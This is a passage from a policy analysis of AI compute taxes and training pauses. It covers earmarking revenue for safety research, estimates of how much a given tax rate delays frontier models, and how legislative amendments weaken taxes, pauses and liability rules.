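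| 2024: repeal the state's carbon market | The market was already paying for transit, clean energy and other programs | 38% in favor of repeal |

The 2016 tax was meant to be revenue-neutral, with the state returning what it collected through tax cuts and rebates. Some environmental and labor groups refused to support it because it funded none of their priorities. Two years later, the sponsors of a new measure called the charge a fee, earmarked the revenue, and won a vote share less than 3 points higher. They also faced stronger opposition, which spent about $31 million, mostly from oil companies.

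The small overall gain may hide larger shifts in both directions. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, by Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, examines the two votes and finds that conservatives preferred the revenue-neutral tax while liberals preferred the fee that paid for green programs. An earmark that pleases one party can therefore lose votes in the other. The paper also estimates that the campaigns reduced support by about 20 percentage points. A drop of that size would take an AI tax from 60 percent in an early poll to 40 percent on election day.

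The 2024 result looks much better for earmarking, but voters were deciding whether to repeal a carbon market that had been running since 2023. By then the state had used some of the revenue for $200 credits on the electricity bills of many lower-income households. State law also required the ballot to warn that repeal would reduce funding for transportation, clean air and other programs. Voters knew what they would lose, and 62 percent of them chose to keep the market. Earmarking may do more to protect an existing tax than to get a new one passed. That protection would matter for an AI tax, because a later majority in Congress could repeal it by reconciliation.

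These results apply only partly to AI. Drivers pay fuel taxes themselves, while companies would pay an AI tax, so voters may resist it less even without an earmark. The link between a fuel tax and a new bus line is also easier to see than the link between a compute tax and research on controlling AI. And trust in government is unusually high in Norway. Lower trust gives Americans more reason to want an earmark, but it may also give them reason to doubt that the government would honor it.

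An experiment could settle some of this by describing the same compute tax to four groups and changing only where the revenue goes: the general budget, a jobs program, equal payments to everyone or safety research. It could use the same sample size as the experiment comparing taxes with pauses.

### What a small share would buy

Safety research is cheap compared with jobs programs or dividends. Warner's bill to end bonus depreciation for AI data centers would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, an average of $2.99 billion a year. If Congress divided that annual amount equally among 340 million Americans, each would get about $8.80. Setting aside 10 percent for safety research would reduce the payment to about $7.90.

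| Revenue | 1% for safety research | 10% for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Average year | $29.9 million | $299 million |
| 2027 | $69 million | $690 million |
| Each year from 2034 | Nothing | Nothing |

Even the 1 percent share would average three times the $10 million ceiling on CAISI's 2026 funding. The *State of AI Report 2025*, edited by the investor Nathan Benaich, estimated that eleven American AI safety organizations would spend about $133 million combined in 2025. The 1 percent share would add a little over a fifth to that total, and the 10 percent share would more than triple it. The estimate leaves out research inside AI companies and at government institutes abroad, and spending has probably grown since, so the actual percentage increase would be smaller.

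The averages are also misleading, because the bill would stop raising money after 2033. A research program that got $690 million in its first year and nothing in its eighth would hire people it couldn't keep. Congress could avoid this by putting the early money into a fund and spending it evenly over time. It would have to specify the transfers in the law, because the Treasury would collect the money from ending the tax break as ordinary corporate income tax, not as a separate stream of revenue.

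*Reducing profit motivations in AI development* argues that because there are so few safety researchers, it should be easy to increase spending on their work. That is true, but getting more good research from the money is harder. At $300,000 a year per researcher, including equipment and overhead, $299 million would pay for about 1,000 people. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that only about 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety, and nearly half of them did non-technical work such as policy. A sudden 10 percent share would therefore go partly to weak projects or to computing power, some of it bought from the companies being taxed.

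### Keeping the money where the law puts it

Lawmakers can offset an earmark by cutting the recipient's other funding. If Congress gave CAISI $29.9 million a year from a tax and then withdrew its ordinary $10 million, the office would gain only $19.9 million. The voters who supported the tax would probably never notice the cut.

California lawmakers went further and diverted money that voters had earmarked. In 1988 the state's voters approved Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and reserved 5 percent of the revenue for research on tobacco-related disease, 20 percent for health education, and a larger share for medical care. In the mid-1990s the legislature, with the support of the state's medical association, moved money from the research and education accounts to medical care. Health groups sued, the courts ruled the transfers illegal, and the state restored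 the funding in 1996.

The health groups could win because voters had written protections into Proposition 99. The legislature could amend it only by a four-fifths vote and only in keeping with its purposes. The new money was also supposed to add to existing services instead of replacing them. A federal AI tax would have much weaker protection, because one Congress can't stop the next from changing an ordinary law.

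Sponsors can still make diversion harder. The Sanders and Warner funds could both pay out only what Congress appropriated, so a hostile majority could leave the money unspent. The Massachusetts fund would let its trustee spend the money without further approval and carry over any balance at the end of the year. Congress could do the same for safety research. Such a provision should have a good chance of passing the Byrd rule alongside the tax, because it directly changes federal spending. Congress could also borrow ARI's condition for companies and release the new money only in years when ordinary funding for the same research had not fallen.

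Strict earmarks also have a drawback, which Faivre and Cen acknowledge. A government can't easily move earmarked revenue when needs change, and the needs created by AI could change within a year or two.

### Depending on the industry

If a tax on training pays safety researchers' salaries, a pause on training would cut their income. They might then hesitate to recommend one, or the government might hesitate to impose it. Leddy reports a related objection to Sanders's fund from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, who argues that a government that owns shares in AI companies can't regulate them neutrally.

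The bill partly addresses this objection. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares, with public safety among its goals, and its representatives on company boards could put safety ahead of profit without being sued for it. But the commission could not use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies, so it might be unable to make several of them slow down together. A company that slowed down alone would have to fear its rivals taking advantage.

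The dividends make the public's income depend partly on the value of AI companies, and a commission can't fix that. If a pause halved that value, the payment that Sanders's office expects would fall from about $1,000 a person to about $500, and opponents of the pause could advertise that loss. Dividends also make the public a more useful ally to AI companies than a jobs program would, because people earn more when the companies grow. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public wealth funds of their own, according to the bill's findings.

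Researchers' dependence on the revenue is probably a smaller problem. Scientists paid from California's cigarette tax kept publishing evidence against smoking, even though every smoker who quit reduced the tax's revenue. Many AI safety researchers already work for AI companies, so a grant from a public fund could make them more independent. The grants would need to come from a body that neither the companies nor the tax collectors control.

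Revenue that falls as AI slows would still be a practical problem, especially if the research were most needed during a pause. Proposition 99's revenue dropped by more than half over three decades as Californians smoked less. The FDA's tobacco fees avoid this problem because Congress fixed the total at $712 million a year, which the agency divides among manufacturers by market share. If sales fall, manufacturers pay more per sale and the total stays the same.

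Congress could likewise charge frontier developers a fixed total of $299 million, divided according to how much computing power each used for training. The research budget would stay the same even if every developer halved its training. The fee would be far too small to slow developers down, but Congress could pass it together with a compute tax whose revenue went elsewhere. Researchers would then lose no funding if the tax reduced training.

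### Competing with jobs and cash

Safety research has few organized supporters. Casar's two unions have millions of members between them, and almost every voter understands the benefit of a $1,000 payment. The thousand or so safety researchers can't match that support, and if their work succeeds, the benefit is that something terrible doesn't happen. Faivre and Cen warn that even workers and consumers are too scattered to defend their share of an AI tax against companies that lobby for exemptions. Safety researchers would have to defend their share against both those companies and the workers.

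They may do better with a small, fixed amount inside a popular bill. Casar's bill would authorize $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, and Warner's fund would set aside $3 million for a study of labor market data. Few voters will campaign for better labor statistics, but a sum that size takes little from the child care centers and training programs that win the bills support. One percent of an average year's revenue in the example above would be $29.9 million, about 1.5 times the amount in Casar's bill.

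Proposition 99 shows the risk of sharing a fund with more popular causes. Funding medical care helped justify the cigarette tax, but it also gave doctors and hospitals a reason to want the money meant for research. When the state's budget was tight, they got that money for a while.

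## Measuring how much slowing survives compromise

In an August 2026 piece for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argued that a tax on AI can't both raise a lot of money and slow AI much. They gave no rates, so a bill's sponsor can't tell how high a tax must be to delay frontier models by a week or by a year. A rough calculation can estimate those rates and allow a comparison of a weakened tax with a weakened pause.

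### From a tax rate to a delay

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* by the research institute Epoch AI (updated November 5, 2026). Each year, developers spend about 3.5 times as much on training than the year before, and a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance, which together roughly account for the growth.

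Suppose a developer plans to spend $1 billion on a training run, and a compute tax adds 10 percent to the cost. If the developer keeps to its budget, it can buy $909 million of computing, 9 percent less than it planned. But a company whose training compute grows fivefold in a year makes up that difference very quickly.

To put this generally, let *t* be the tax as a share of the cost of compute, and let *g* be the factor by which training compute grows each year. The tax divides the compute a developer can afford by 1 + *t*. The delay is the time that growth takes to multiply it by 1 + *t* again:

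**delay in years = ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(g)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With *g* = 5, a 3 percent tax delays a model of a given size by about 7 days and a 10 percent tax by about 22 days. Doubling the cost of compute delays it by about five months. A one-year delay requires a 400 percent tax, which makes compute cost five times as much. Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 6 for the yearly growth factor, and within that range the 10 percent tax delays a model by 19 to 25 days.

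These delays don't accumulate. If the tax stays at 10 percent for ten years, each model released in that time arrives about 22 days later than it would have without the tax.

The formula holds under these assumptions:

- Each developer spends the same total as it would have without the tax, and pays the tax out of that total.
- The tax raises the price of all training compute by the full rate, and nobody avoids it.
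- Training compute would otherwise keep growing fivefold a year.
- A model's capabilities depend only on how much compute the developer used to train it.
- Every frontier developer pays, and the tax starts at its full rate and stays there.

None of these is exactly true, and the first is the most important for the supposed conflict between revenue and slowing.

### When revenue and slowing conflict

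Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at almost $10 billion, a rate of about $40 billion a year. The table shows how much a tax on all of that spending would raise in a year and how much delay it would cause. The left side assumes that Anthropic keeps its total budget the same, and the right side assumes that it responds more strongly, buying about 2 percent less compute for every 1 percent rise in cost.

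| Tax on compute | Delay, same budget | Revenue, same budget | Delay, budget cut | Revenue, budget cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 days | $1.2 billion | 13 days | $1.1 billion |
| 10% | 22 days | $3.6 billion | 43 days | $3.3 billion |
| 100% | 5 months | $20 billion | 10 months | $10 billion |
| 400% | 1 year | $32 billion | 2 years | $6.4 billion |

If the company keeps its budget, a higher tax rate increases both revenue and delay. If it cuts its budget, the 400 percent tax causes more than twice the delay of the 100 percent tax but raises less money. The conflict Gordon and Patel describe between revenue and delay is therefore real, but on these assumptions it starts at rates far above any that Congress is considering. At 3 or 10 percent, a legislator who wants revenue and one who wants delay should both want a higher rate.

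They will disagree sooner about what to tax. A tax on windfall profits, meaning profits well above what investors needed to justify investing, could raise a great deal of money without slowing development, because the investment would still be worth making. Gordon and Patel add that such profits are hard to tax under current law and may be years away. Faivre and Cen favor AI taxes but accept that taxing data centers' energy or water use might mainly encourage efficiency rather than reduce the number of data centers.

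A legislator who wants revenue from a tax also has to count the revenue lost from other taxes. Lautz and colleagues estimate that Senator Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, but only $18.2 billion after accounting for the lower income and payroll tax revenue from a slightly smaller economy. They estimate that output would fall by less than 0.05 percent, so even a small slowdown can cost the Treasury a large share of what a small tax raises.

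### How developers might respond

Research on other industries suggests that companies may cut their research budgets when costs rise. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* reports that earlier studies found companies did about 1 percent less research for each 1 percent rise in the cost of research, which would leave their budgets roughly unchanged. Recent estimates range from 2 to 4 percent, which would mean smaller budgets. At 4 percent, a 10 percent compute tax would cause a delay of nearly three months.

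Those estimates come from tax credits for ordinary corporate research and may overstate the response, because a company can relabel existing spending as research to claim a credit. Frontier developers also expect winning their race to be extremely profitable, so they may prefer to raise their budgets. A developer that raises its budget by the full amount of the tax isn't delayed.

A 10 percent tax on AI chips probably wouldn't stop companies from financing their purchases. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion in debt to buy Google's AI chips for Anthropic to lease. The chip company Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent interest without Broadcom's support, relying on Anthropic's payments and the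 resale value of the chips. A 10 percent tax on the whole purchase would have been about $3.5 billion, less than investors lent without that support. Anthropic's compute spending has also been growing fourfold a year, so the tax would raise its bill by about as much as 25 days of growth.

A shortage of chips could weaken the tax's effect further. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. When supply is that tight, sellers charge as much as buyers will pay. A tax on every buyer lowers the price they will offer for chips, so the tax comes largely out of the sellers' profits and the same companies get the same chips. Chipmakers might invest less as a result, but that would take years to affect training.

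During a chip shortage, a tax on frontier training alone would work better, because untaxed buyers could outbid frontier developers. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so there are many untaxed buyers. Exempting ordinary cloud customers can therefore make a tax slow frontier AI more, although it reduces the revenue.

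The delay from a token tax depends instead on how customers respond. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) preliminarily estimate that customers buy slightly more than 1 percent fewer tokens when the price rises by 1 percent. Their total spending, including the tax, would then hardly change, so a 10 percent tax would leave the developer with about 9 percent less revenue. If the developer cut its training budget by the same share, the delay would again be about 22 days, but if investors made up the lost revenue, there would be no delay.

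### Better algorithms shorten the delay

A developer that buys less compute can still improve its algorithms and data, so that it needs less compute for the same result. If these improvements multiply the value of each FLOP by *a* every year and the tax doesn't affect them, the formula becomes:

**delay in years = ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(g × a)**

Estimates of *a* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that puts it at roughly 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the writer's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

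| Tax on compute | No progress in algorithms | a = 2 | a = 6 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 days | 5 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 15 days | 10 days | 9 days |
| 100% | 157 days | 110 days | 74 days | 65 days |
| 400% | 365 days | 255 days | 173 days | 150 days |

These shorter delays may understate the tax's effect, because progress in algorithms seems to need compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scales, so a developer that trained smaller models would have gained less from them. If every improvement depended on scale in this way, a tax that set compute back by 22 days would also set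 algorithms back by 22 days, and the overall delay would be the full 22 days.

The evidence for that is thin. The experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates their results to 10²³ FLOP, a hundred thousand times the compute of the largest test. Epoch AI's writer also credits much of the recent progress to better training data and notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. A compute tax would do little to slow improvements that come from better data, except where developers use compute to generate that data.

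The tax also rewards efficiency, which could shorten the delay further. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find cheaper ways to train and run its models. A developer would need a 10 percent efficiency gain that it would not otherwise have found to fully offset a 10 percent tax. DeepSeek's case doesn't show that a small tax would produce such a gain, because the export limits were a much harsher constraint and DeepSeek had other reasons to save money.

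### How much more likely must the tax be?

A year-long worldwide pause in the growth of training compute would delay the next generation of models by 365 days, compared with 22 days for a 10 percent tax. If compromise shortens both delays by the same proportion, the tax must be about 17 times as likely to pass as the pause to produce the same expected delay. For example, a 10 percent tax with a 50 percent chance of passing would produce about the same expected delay as a pause with a 3 percent chance. A 3 percent tax would have to be about 54 times as likely to pass as the pause.

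Progress in algorithms doesn't change the roughly 17-to-1 ratio between the pause's delay and the tax's, provided it continues at the same rate under both measures. With *a* = 6, the delay falls from 365 days to 173 for the pause and from 22 days to 10 for the tax, so both lose about half of their effect.

No legislature is likely to pass a pause that strict, however, and a few amendments can remove most of a pause's effect. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a pause applied only to runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, twice that size, developers could keep growing for about five months before they reached the limit. A one-year pause would then delay them by seven months, and a six-month pause by only 25 days, hardly longer than the delay from the 10 percent tax. At a threshold of 10²⁸ FLOP, developers would need almost two years to reach the limit, so a one-year pause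 would end before it stopped anyone. Companies don't always publish the size of their runs, and the limits would take effect sooner if some have already trained larger models.

Sponsors can protect a pause against compromise by starting with a low threshold. The threshold in Casar and Sanders's superintelligence bill, 10²⁵ FLOP, is a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Congress could raise it fiftyfold and still forbid anything larger than that run. But the low threshold also guards against better algorithms, which allow smaller runs to match today's best models. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a run at the bill's threshold could match today's largest in a little over two years. Raising the threshold would shorten that delay, and raising it the full fiftyfold would eliminate it.

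Leakage limits a pause differently from a tax. Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If only the United States paused and Chinese developers kept their pace, they would catch up after about seven months and then move ahead, so a longer pause would not delay the world's most capable models any further. A 22-day delay would survive because it is much shorter than that lag.

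That is a pessimistic view of an American pause, since Chinese developers learn from American models and have much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the largest American site. China might therefore take much longer than seven months to catch up without new American models to learn from.

Exemptions can defeat either measure if they cover a leading developer, because the most capable model comes from whichever leading developer is least restricted. For example, if a pause exempts military work, a leading lab with a large military contract can keep advancing while the others wait.

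The largest uncertainty is what happens after a pause ends. The 365-day figure assumes that developers resume with runs of the old size and then grow at the old rate. If the overhang from the pause lets them start with much larger runs, most of the delay could disappear within months, though felipecalerof doesn't expect models to catch up completely. A repealed tax has the same problem, because developers can immediately spend their whole budgets on compute again.

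| Version of the pause | Delay | How many times as likely the 10% tax must be |
|---|---|---|
| One year, worldwide, stops all growth | 12 months | 17 |
| One year, United States only, China keeps its pace | 7 months | 10 |
| One year, only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | 7 months | 10 |
| The same, with half the delay lost to catch-up | 3.5 months | 5 |
| Six months, only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | 25 days | 1.2 |
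| One year, only runs above 10²⁸ FLOP | None | The tax is better at any chance |

The last column is based on the tax's full delay. If evasion removes a tenth of that delay and the tax has a 50 percent chance of passing, the expected slowing is 0.5 × 22 days × 0.9, or about 10 days. A one-year pause on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP that loses half its delay to catch-up would need a 10 percent chance of passing to match that.

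Construction bans need a separate calculation because their effect is delayed. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so a one-year national moratorium would begin to reduce the supply of compute only after it ended.

### What a single amendment can cost

Some compromises reduce a measure's effect in proportion, while others leave almost nothing. To compare them, suppose a developer is about to spend $1 billion on a training run whose model has a one in 100 chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If the developer has to pay or insure against all of it, its costs rise by 10 percent, as they would under a 10 percent compute tax. (The example assumes that the developer could pay $10 billion, that the insurance premium equals the expected claims, and that the expected cost comes out of the training budget.)

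| Measure | First draft | After one amendment | Delay before | Delay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | 10% rate | 5% rate | 22 days | 11 days |
| Compute tax | No exemptions | Half of each run exempt | 22 days | 11 days |
| Strict liability | Unlimited damages | Damages capped at $1 billion | 22 days | 2 days |
| Strict liability | No safe harbor | Immunity for publishing a safety plan | 22 days | Almost none |
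| Insurance mandate | $10 billion of cover | $100 million of cover | 22 days | 5 hours |
| One-year pause | Stops runs larger than today's | Stops runs above 10²⁷ FLOP | 12 months | 7 months |
| One-year pause | Stops runs larger than today's | Stops runs above 10²⁸ FLOP | 12 months | None |
| One-year pause | Lasts 12 months | Lasts 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |

Supporters will notice a lower tax rate or a shorter pause, because everyone understands that 5 percent is half of 10 percent and six months is half of a year. They are less likely to notice a change in the compute threshold above which a pause applies, because 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ look almost the same to most people. Companies also know how large their next training runs will be, while the public doesn't, so companies can offer to support a pause with a threshold they don't expect to reach before the pause expires.

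Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold even if Congress never amends it. If they improve sixfold a year, Congress would have to halve the threshold about every five months to keep the same capabilities out of reach. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that favors halting frontier development, gives a much higher estimate, which would require halving the threshold every two months. That estimate depends on weights the author assigned by judgment, but even a much slower rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

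Tax exemptions are easy to miss because they are usually in the definitions. Warner's bill exempts data centers with a Gold or Platinum certificate for energy and environmental design. Lautz and colleagues' central estimate is that 45 percent of data centers would pay, assuming that half do enough AI work to be covered and that 10 percent of those have a certificate. Their low estimate is about 26 percent. A developer that earns a certificate may use less energy, but it can train just as large a model. The table's estimate of the delay from a tax with exemptions is also on the high side, because it assumes that developers can't move work from the taxed half to the exempt half. If they can move all of it, the tax causes no delay.

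A late start date is easy to see, but supporters may underestimate how much slowing it gives up. If a 10 percent tax starts in 2029 instead of 2027, developers can train models untaxed for two more years. If their training runs grow fivefold each year, they become 25 times as large in that time.

An amendment can remove most of the expected cost of a liability law without changing the law's name. In the example, a cap on damages removes nine-tenths of that cost, but sponsors who agree to it can still announce that developers face strict liability. A defense for developers that took reasonable care turns strict liability back into something close to negligence. Low insurance limits are also hard to recognize from the dollar amount, since the $100 million of cover in the example is only 1 percent of the possible harm.

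A cap on compute can stop limiting total compute and still be called a cap. Bornstein and Bedi describe two ways to give out free allowances in a trading system. The government can base a company's allowance on its past use, so a company that used 100 units might get 95 the next year. Even a constant allowance would freeze compute use in an industry that wants to grow fivefold. Alternatively, the government can set a standard for compute per unit of output and give companies more allowances when they produce more. That rewards efficiency and gives companies less reason to move abroad, but total compute can grow without limit. A legislature could switch from one method to the other in a technical amendment that few of the cap's supporters would read.

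Before negotiations begin, a campaign can protect itself by having someone estimate how each likely amendment would change the delay, in days, and by deciding the shortest delay it will accept.

### Does a weak law lead to a stronger one?

Supporters may accept a weak law because they hope to strengthen it later. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner argued in 2017 that climate policy had often developed this way. California and the European Union supported clean energy before they put a price on carbon. That support made the technology cheaper and created companies that wanted stricter climate policy. Pahle and colleagues (2018) argued more generally that an early policy can make a stricter one possible later if it removes a specific obstacle, such as high costs, opposition from affected groups or a lack of capable institutions.

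This research gives only limited support for starting with a small AI tax. California and Europe started mostly by helping cleaner competitors, not by lightly penalizing polluters. Solar companies gained customers when coal became more expensive, but no comparable industry can replace frontier training. Companies that audit or insure AI models might gain from stricter rules, but many would lose business if developers trained fewer models. Households receiving dividends from AI companies would have a reason to oppose a stricter law.

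A small compute tax can remove the institutional obstacle to a cap. To collect a tax on each FLOP, a government has to record how much compute every developer uses, and it would need the same records to enforce a cap. A 3 percent compute tax might be worth passing for those records even though it delays a model by only a week. A revenue tax doesn't produce them, because the tax authority learns only what a company sold.

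Sponsors can also write the increases into the first law, so that legislators would have to vote only once. To slow the growth of training compute from fivefold to fourfold a year, a tax would have to raise the cost of compute by another 25 percent every year. The tax rate would be 25 percent in the first year, 56 percent in the second and 95 percent in the third, when the delay would reach five months. Unlike a constant tax, this one would add to the delay every year.

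Legislators can still vote to stop a scheduled tax increase. The American methane charge was due to rise from $900 to $1,500 a ton within two years, but Congress postponed the charge. British Columbia's carbon tax started at 10 Canadian dollars a ton in 2008 and rose on schedule to 30 dollars in 2012. The province then froze it for six years, raised it again to 80 dollars and abolished it for consumers in 2025. The low starting rate helped the province enact the tax and later raise it, but the planned increases couldn't bind later governments.

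A weak measure may also displace a stronger one by making people think the problem has been dealt with. Three behavioral scientists looked for this effect in six experiments published in 2019, most of them about climate policy. They asked Americans about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and about a gentler "nudge" that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, which had 201 participants, 70 percent supported the tax when it was the only policy on offer. Only 55 percent supported it when they could also choose the nudge, even though they were free to choose both.

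In another experiment, with 802 people, the researchers described the tax as more painful. Support for it fell from 45 to 26 percent when the nudge was also available. Support was 44 percent when the nudge was about retirement savings instead, so people were not simply reluctant to choose two policies. The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, where support for the carbon tax was 76 percent among those asked about it first and 59 percent among those asked about the nudge first. The size of the effect varied, and in one experiment with 800 people the drops of 8 points could have been due to chance.

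In the last experiment, 72 percent of people who first heard that the nudge would reduce total emissions very little supported the tax, compared with 60 percent of those who had not heard this. Support for the nudge hardly changed. A campaign for a 3 percent compute tax could therefore tell people that the tax would delay AI by about a week. If people reacted the same way, the compute tax would lose few supporters, and more of them would still support a stronger law.

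These results may not carry over well to AI taxes. The nudge cost people almost nothing, so it is closer to a disclosure law or a voluntary accord than to a tax that companies would fight. Participants also made hypothetical choices in one sitting, whereas a weak law might build support over several years. The experiments are therefore compatible with the research on sequencing, because a weak alternative can draw support away from a stronger law while legislators are choosing between the two and still make the stronger law easier to pass later.

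Even a little displacement would matter, because a weak tax slows AI so little. A 3 percent tax gains 7 days of delay. If passing it reduced the chance of a later one-year pause by 2 percentage points, the expected loss would also be about 7 days. A 10 percent tax would break even if it reduced that chance by 6 points. Neither reduction is large compared with the drops in public support in the experiments, though a drop in support may not lower the chance of enactment by the same amount. If the weak tax instead raised the chance of a pause by a few points, that could easily be its main benefit.

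### A cap with a tax below it

felipecalerof proposes combining the two instruments. The government would set a hard cap on the compute that each company may use for research and development in a year. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax whose rate rose as they came closer to it, and smaller developers would pay nothing. A separate limit on the size of any single training run would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one very large model.

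He would use both because AI could cause different kinds of harm. If a model is either safe or catastrophic, a tax is risky because nobody can be sure what rate will keep companies below the dangerous level. A tax works better for harms that grow gradually, such as job losses, because companies can still pay for the most valuable work and give up the rest. He would also tax the use of the most capable models if they turned out to replace workers. He allows that a full pause may be better if the harm would come suddenly or without reliable warning signs, or if preparation would take too long for a gradual slowdown.

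Most of the slowing would come from the cap. If companies want to increase their research compute fivefold a year and the cap allows it only to double, they would fall about seven months further behind their intended pace every year. To have the same effect, a tax would have to multiply the cost of compute by 2.5 each year, which means a rate of 150 percent in the first year and 525 percent in the second. Because the cap keeps rising, companies can release some of the overhang that would build up during a full pause.

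The proposal also gives companies a reason to do safety work, since a company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it can manage faster progress safely. That incentive is sensible, but it creates another way to weaken the policy, because every large developer could get a higher cap if regulators accept weak evidence.

He mentions other weaknesses himself. A company could split into several, each with its own cap, so the law would have to count related firms together. Caps would stop only the leading companies, allowing others to catch up, which could make some risks worse. Officials would also have to decide whether generating training data or using AI inside the company counts as research. They could check a company's figure for research compute by subtracting the compute it used for customers from the total it owned, but the company might exaggerate its customers' use.

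felipecalerof sees an argument for starting with a weak version and tightening it as evidence of danger appears. He also gives the argument against this, which is that a government that has the power to slow AI may use it when another tool would be better. Automatic triggers could limit that discretion. The law could tighten the cap when a measure of AI capabilities rises faster than a set rate, so that officials would not have to act within weeks of a warning.

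In the United States, the tax and the cap would probably need separate votes, because the tax could pass through budget reconciliation but the cap would need 60 senators. Replacing the cap with a prohibitive top tax rate probably wouldn't avoid this, since hardly anyone would pay that rate and a senator could object to it separately under the Byrd rule. If only the lower rates passed, the combined design would cause a delay of days or weeks. Taxing research compute, measured in FLOP, instead of revenue would still be worthwhile, because a later Congress could use the records companies had already filed to enforce a cap.
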